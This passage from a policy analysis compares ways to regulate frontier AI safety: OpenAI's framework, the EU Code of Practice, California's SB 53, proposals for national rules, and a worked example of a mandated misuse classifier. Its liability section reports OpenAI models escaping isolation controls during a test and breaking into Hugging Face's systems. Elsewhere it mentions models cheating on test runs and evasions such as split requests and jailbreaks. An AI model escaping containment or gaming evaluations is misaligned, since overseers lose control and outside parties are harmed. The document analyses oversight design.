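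The framework was least specific about the most dangerous models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, noted that the company had not yet specified its responses to the "Critical" thresholds, which concern qualitatively new threats. OpenAI expected to update the text before any model reached them. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its Astra model had come close to the Critical threshold for hacking. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that threshold. A reviewer who applied the 2025 text to Astra could have asked whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but would have had no list of Critical-level safeguards to check.

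### A goal with replaceable measures: the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning severe risks that could spread widely. The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which developers can use to show that they comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code about these models. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed this part would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

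A developer that signs must set its own security goal naming the attackers it intends to stop. These must include non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes employees with access to systems that process the weights, but it would probably satisfy this wording because it still covers other insiders.

An appendix then lists security measures, each with an objective. For example, the developer must keep an internal registry of all the devices and locations that store the weights, to account for every copy. This helps catch forgotten backups that an auditor of access controls might miss. The developer must also encrypt stored weights, review at least every six months who may access them, and harden the software that can access them, such as by limiting how fast it can output data. The appendix does not list two-party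 authorization.

A developer may replace a listed measure if the alternative achieves the same objective, but it must justify the replacement in a report to the EU's AI Office before it puts the model on the market. The reviewer can judge the replacement against that objective. The comparison would be fairly simple if a company kept its encryption keys in a different type of secure chip from the one listed. If it replaced encryption with guards and locked doors, the reviewer could object that these do not stop an insider who is allowed through the door. The Pentagon's Inspector General made a similar objection in the 2022 audit.

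The list allows other exceptions. It calls for regular outside security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", so a company with a strong security team could conclude that it doesn't need them. Several measures apply only "as appropriate". The whole security commitment lapses if the weights of a more capable model are already publicly available, presumably because a thief would then gain little by stealing the weaker one.

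#### Testing under the Code

For misuse, the Code sets no comparable minimum. It lists filtering inputs and outputs as one of several example safeguards, and requires the chosen safeguards to be sufficiently robust against attacks such as jailbreaking. The developer must test how well they work, whether people have circumvented them, and how likely they are to become less effective.

Independent evaluators must normally take part. A developer can go without them if the model is about as safe as an earlier model that has been through the process, or if it searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. In that case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The developer defines acceptable risk, but it must use measurable levels of capability for the main risks, add a safety margin and justify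 the result to the AI Office.

The report to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples are enough to show what a test looks like but too few to reliably catch occasional problems. If a model had cheated in 10 percent of the runs, five random samples would have only a 41 percent chance of including a cheating run. The office would need 29 samples to raise that chance to 95 percent, and it has the right to ask for more than five.

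Outside evaluators who study a model after its release also get some protection. The developer may not normally delay their findings by more than 30 business days, and it may not retaliate against them if they follow certain rules. By contrast, Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October 2026 review entirely. The public sees much less than the AI Office. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers publish only high-level summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only when needed to reduce risks.

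### A plan the developer writes itself: California's SB 53

Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a more demanding bill, Senate Bill 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and convened a working group, whose recommendations led to SB 53 in 2025. A California Assembly committee analysis described the new bill as "very light-touch", with transparency as its main tool.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The law lists the topics the framework must cover, such as how the developer applies safeguards and incorporates recognised standards, but the developer supplies the content. The state Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First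 AI Safety Act*.

This means a company could break the law by breaking its own promises. If its framework states that two people approve every export of model weights, one export with a single approval could be a violation. If it promises only "appropriate access controls", the Attorney General would have to prove that the controls were inappropriate. A company therefore takes on more legal risk by being precise, although outsiders need that precision to check whether it complies.

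In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) stated that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". There are innocent reasons to have two documents, since regulators and engineers need different things. But if only the governance framework counts under SB 53, a company could drop a promise that appears only in the other document without breaking this part of the law.

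*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), lists how much detail to require as one of the main choices California still faces. It describes the law as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. The law is also meant to produce evidence for later policies, and it has already inspired similar policies in New York and Illinois. One of the report's authors has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

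This approach works only if frameworks are detailed enough for a government body to find a claim false. "We screen traffic for dangerous requests" is almost impossible to disprove, so a framework needs more specific claims, such as "A classifier scores every message on these four routes." A framework can also be too detailed. A published blocking threshold, for example, would help attackers and would be out of date by the next software release. A reasonable compromise would be for companies to publish each safeguard's name, what it covers and how they measure it, and to give the exact settings to the government in confidence.

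### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that policymakers start by requiring developers to follow high-level principles, such as that AI systems should be safe and secure. Regulators and third parties would closely oversee how developers apply these principles, while governments urgently build their own expertise. Over time, the requirements should probably become more specific. A specific rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities with a set protocol.

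They reason that specific rules are easier to enforce but soon become outdated and encourage box-ticking, whereas principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. They list seven assumptions behind the recommendation, including that many safety practices are still new, that developers are best placed to improve them, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They think a more rules-heavy approach might be better if these assumptions are wrong.

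The assumption about new practices is wrong for some safeguards. Multi-factor authentication, access logs and approval by a second person were standard security measures long before frontier AI, so there is little reason to delay requiring them. But tests for whether a model behaves well only because it recognises the test are still changing quickly, and a fixed protocol might be useless within a year. Schuett and colleagues allow for this difference. They expect the right level of detail to vary between requirements, and they start with some specific rules.

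The EU has followed roughly this path, with a general duty in the AI Act and more specific measures in the Code. The drafting chairs wanted the Commission to review the chapter regularly, such as every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases. Without a schedule, it is easy to postpone the specific rules indefinitely. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI suggests that governments follow a similar sequence by establishing agreed safeguards now and strengthening them as capabilities grow. It has also called for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as a goal and offers OpenAI's current guidelines as a start.

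Anthropic's policy moved in the opposite direction, from lists of controls towards arguments about risk. A regulator that expects practice to develop into rules should therefore not assume that companies will write them.

| Design | What is named | What result is required | Who tests | Are substitutes allowed? | What an outsider can confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor and test: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Security practices; misuse safeguards only as examples | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | OpenAI, with third parties if it sees a need | Yes, for misuse safeguards | The public: what OpenAI discloses. An auditor with access: the security practices |
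| Goal and equivalents: EU Code | Security measures; misuse safeguards only as examples | Risks are acceptable under criteria the developer justifies | The developer and, normally, independent evaluators | Yes, if they achieve the listed objective | The AI Office: reports, test samples and reasons for substitutes. The public: summaries |
| Self-written plan: SB 53 | Whatever the developer puts in its framework | The developer follows its framework | Mainly the developer; the Attorney General can sue | Yes, if the developer's framework allows them | The public: whether a framework exists and covers the listed topics |
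| Principles, then rules: Schuett and colleagues | Little at first, more later | Broad aims such as safety and security | Developers, under close oversight by regulators and third parties | Widely at first, less later | At first, mostly what overseers with access can judge |

### A classifier duty, worked through

To see how the parts of a hybrid rule could fit together, suppose a law requires a developer to use classifiers to screen for help with biological and chemical weapons. The figures below are invented but realistic enough to show where such a rule would succeed and fail.

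| Part of the rule | An evasion it should catch | What could still get past |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier scores every request and answer on every route to the model | Leaving out a cloud partner or an internal tool | A copy of the model that nobody has listed |
| A log records each exemption, with a reason, an approver and an end date | Quietly exempting customers who complain | A vetted scientist who misuses an exemption |
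| An outside body writes the test requests and keeps them secret | Training the classifier on the test questions | A weapons project split into requests that each look harmless |
| The classifier fails if it misses 1 percent of test requests, or if experts find a universal jailbreak within 200 hours | Installing a token filter | Attackers with more skill or patience than the testers |
| The regulator revises the topics and methods every 12 months | Screening only for last year's dangers | A danger that emerges just after a revision |

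#### Coverage and exemptions

Each day, the number of messages the model handled should equal the number the classifier scored plus the number covered by logged exemptions. A program can check this, so the regulator could require an alert within 24 hours of any mismatch.

"All traffic" is a demanding standard. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI monitors most internal and external uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools. Monitoring differs from blocking, but a developer whose classifier covered only "most" uses would break this rule. The developer would have to extend the classifier to the rest or log them as exemptions, which would at least let the regulator see which uses are not screened.

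#### The failure threshold

The outside body can't measure the true miss rate exactly, so it has to decide how many misses to allow in a sample. Suppose it sends 1,000 harmful requests and fails any classifier that misses more than four. A classifier whose true miss rate is 1 percent would miss ten on average and pass about 3 percent of the time. One with a true miss rate of 0.2 percent would pass about 95 percent of the time.

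The test would often fail classifiers that meet the rule. One that misses 0.5 percent of requests, half the rate the rule allows, would pass only 44 percent of the time. With 4,000 requests and a limit of 29 misses, it would pass about 98 percent of the time, and the test would still fail more than 95 percent of classifiers that miss 1 percent. The larger test is fairer to developers, but the regulator would have to write four times as many requests.

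The rules should also limit retakes. If a developer could take the smaller test ten times and submit the best result, a classifier that misses 1 percent would have about a one in four chance of passing at least once. The outside body should count every attempt and publish the total.

The miss rate applies only to requests like those in the test, so the rule also requires 200 hours of attacks by experts who can adapt after each failure. Anthropic's testers needed an average of 27 hours to find each universal jailbreak in one system, which would probably have failed this part of the rule.

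#### Keeping the test secret

A developer could pass the test with a strict classifier and then loosen it, so the outside body should repeat the test every three months on the live service, without notice and through ordinary accounts. However, the developer's servers would receive every test request. The EU Code bars developers from storing or analysing outside evaluators' test runs without permission, but a developer cannot apply that protection to unannounced tests because it doesn't know which accounts belong to the testers. The outside body would therefore have to use each request only once.

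The regulator can also use the test to judge substitutes. If a developer removed the dangerous knowledge from its model and wanted to drop the classifier, the regulator could send the same requests to the new model. It would also have to check that the knowledge was really gone, for example by having experts try to recover it through further training. This is much better than arguing about whether a different measure is "equivalent", but it works only for safeguards whose effect a test can measure, and there is no similar test for replacing two-party authorization.

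The old rule should remain in force after the revision date until the regulator replaces it. Otherwise a developer could benefit from delaying the revision.

#### What it would cost

Computing is probably the largest expense. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead. If a classifier added the same overhead, a service that needed 1,000 chips would need 1,200. A small classifier that passed only suspicious messages to a larger one could be much cheaper.

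The testing takes expert time. If writing and checking a request takes half an hour, 1,000 new requests every three months take 2,000 hours a year. Four rounds of expert attacks add 800 hours, for a total of 2,800 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's work. At $200 an hour, that is $560,000 per developer. The larger test would add 6,000 hours. The outside body could avoid most of the writing time by testing all developers with the same requests in the same week, before any of them had time to adapt.

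The classifier would also burden users by blocking some harmless messages. If it wrongly blocked 0.1 percent of ten million harmless messages a day, 10,000 would fail daily. Biologists and chemists would be affected most, and their complaints would put pressure on the company to grant exemptions. The rule does not limit wrongful blocking, because a company that wants customers already has a strong reason to limit it.

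### Proposals for national rules

SB 53 does not settle whether a developer's plan is good enough. In August 2026, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposed that the US government add that judgement by setting minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks. The standards would cover companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

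Government examiners would check whether a developer follows its framework, and whether the framework meets the federal minimum. ARI thinks accredited private firms could eventually take over much of the work of checking compliance, but that the government should never delegate the review of the framework itself, because it involves a policy judgement about how much safety is enough. ARI also says examiners need to both test models and inspect companies, because a test can show that a model has crossed a danger threshold without the developer responding, and an inspection can show that the developer never ran the test.

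In the last of ARI's three phases, a developer would choose one private examiner for each type of risk and the government would assign another. This resembles the Gujarat audit reform, except that the developer would keep some choice of examiner. The government would still do some of the examinations itself so that it could repeat the private firms' work.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also proposes that every AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with limited supervision, should have its own identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose and only the permissions it needs. The most consequential systems would also need an external "safety brake" that could pause or shut them down. An auditor could check the owner and permissions from records, and test the brake by using it.

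Both proposals give governments the final say over requirements and also use private testers. They differ more over whom to regulate. ARI would limit its rules to a handful of developers, while Microsoft would also place duties on companies that provide computing power or build applications. Microsoft develops AI models and sells computing power, so it has a commercial interest in how governments divide these duties.

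They also differ over what happens between releases. ARI would apply its standards to models that a company uses only internally, and would have developers report every quarter on how far AI has automated their research. Microsoft would require testing before release, although it would also place separate, graduated limits on autonomous AI research. A test before release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which happened while OpenAI was evaluating its models internally.

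ARI's floor could never fall from one cycle to the next. Regulators could relax a technical requirement if safety science allowed it, but they could not reduce the safety margin. This would prevent a company from weakening its framework in a footnote, but it assumes that people can compare safety margins across different safeguards, which they often can't. If a developer replaced several access controls with one new system, examiners might disagree about whether the margin had grown or shrunk.

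If people dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI would halt further development or deployment until the dispute is resolved. In 2026, METR and Anthropic disagreed over whether a roughly twofold research speed-up had crossed a twofold threshold. Experts often disagree in this way, so under a halting rule, much would depend on what counts as a dispute and who can start one.

Under ARI's plan, a company that met the federal standard would satisfy any state requirement that was equivalent or weaker, but states could demand more. This protects states from a weak federal standard, but it also lets requirements differ from state to state. ARI writes that the Trump administration is already "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A developer cannot show that it meets unspecified criteria, and the public cannot tell whether officials apply them consistently.

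### Paying for both kinds of rule

One objection to hybrids is that they combine the burdens of both kinds of rule. The developer has to install the named measures, even if it could reach the result without them, and also pay for the test. The regulator needs inspectors who can read access logs and experts who can judge a red-teaming exercise. The list of measures could also go out of date and the goal could be expensive to enforce, which are faults that Schuett and colleagues describe in the two kinds of rule.

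Requiring basic security measures seems to add little burden, because a developer with model weights worth stealing should have multi-factor authentication and access logs anyway, and there are few frontier developers. The burden is a much stronger objection to requiring a measure as expensive as a classifier on all traffic. A company with a safer model and no classifier might have to spend a fifth more on computing to add one, without reducing the risk. A rule can avoid that waste by allowing substitutes that pass the same test.

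The shortage of qualified people is harder to fix with money. The chairs who drafted the EU chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the total staff implementing the AI Act to reach 200. They warned that slow hiring and low pay would lead the best candidates to take other jobs. A hybrid rule that goes unenforced for lack of time could be worse than a short list of required measures that is checked, because the public would wrongly believe that an expert had tested the result.

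A rule could save money by giving developers a lighter test if they use the listed measures and a full test if they use substitutes. This would work for encryption, where the standard method is well understood. It would be risky for classifiers, because a developer could install a weak one and still qualify for the lighter test.

### Liability after harm

A lawsuit can also check an outcome, but only after something has gone wrong. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026) reports the state's allegation that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges that its models were running with reduced safeguards for a test, got past the controls meant to isolate them, and compromised Hugging Face's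 systems and parts of OpenAI's own. It says nobody instructed them to target Hugging Face.

Once such an attack has happened, a court does not need a simulation to estimate how likely it was. The court can also order a company to hand over documents and make employees testify under oath, which METR cannot do. A developer would still have to explain the attack even if it had passed every test it designed for itself.

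But a claim that harm was foreseeable requires the state to argue about what OpenAI should have expected and which safeguards it should have used. A rule that named the necessary controls would simplify part of that argument, since the state could show that one was missing. The California Legislature wrote in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that safety depends partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. A developer that had installed every listed control could cite them as evidence of care, so an outdated list might help a careless company defend itself.

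The prospect of liability may influence companies before any court rules. By August, OpenAI had tightened its isolation and network controls and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). California sued three months later, so the suit itself cannot have caused those changes. OpenAI may have acted because it feared legal action, wanted to protect its reputation or was alarmed by what its models had done.

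SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a company that spends heavily on computing, and skipping an expensive safeguard could save far more. The total penalty would depend largely on whether a court counted a month without screening as one violation or as millions.

Liability works well for harms that leave a surviving victim, a traceable cause and a defendant who can pay. The Hugging Face break-in had an identifiable victim and records that led back to OpenAI's agents. If someone stole a model's weights and used them to help make a weapon, investigators might never find out which model was involved. If the weapon killed thousands of people, the damages could exceed the developer's assets, and a judgment years later would not undo the harm.
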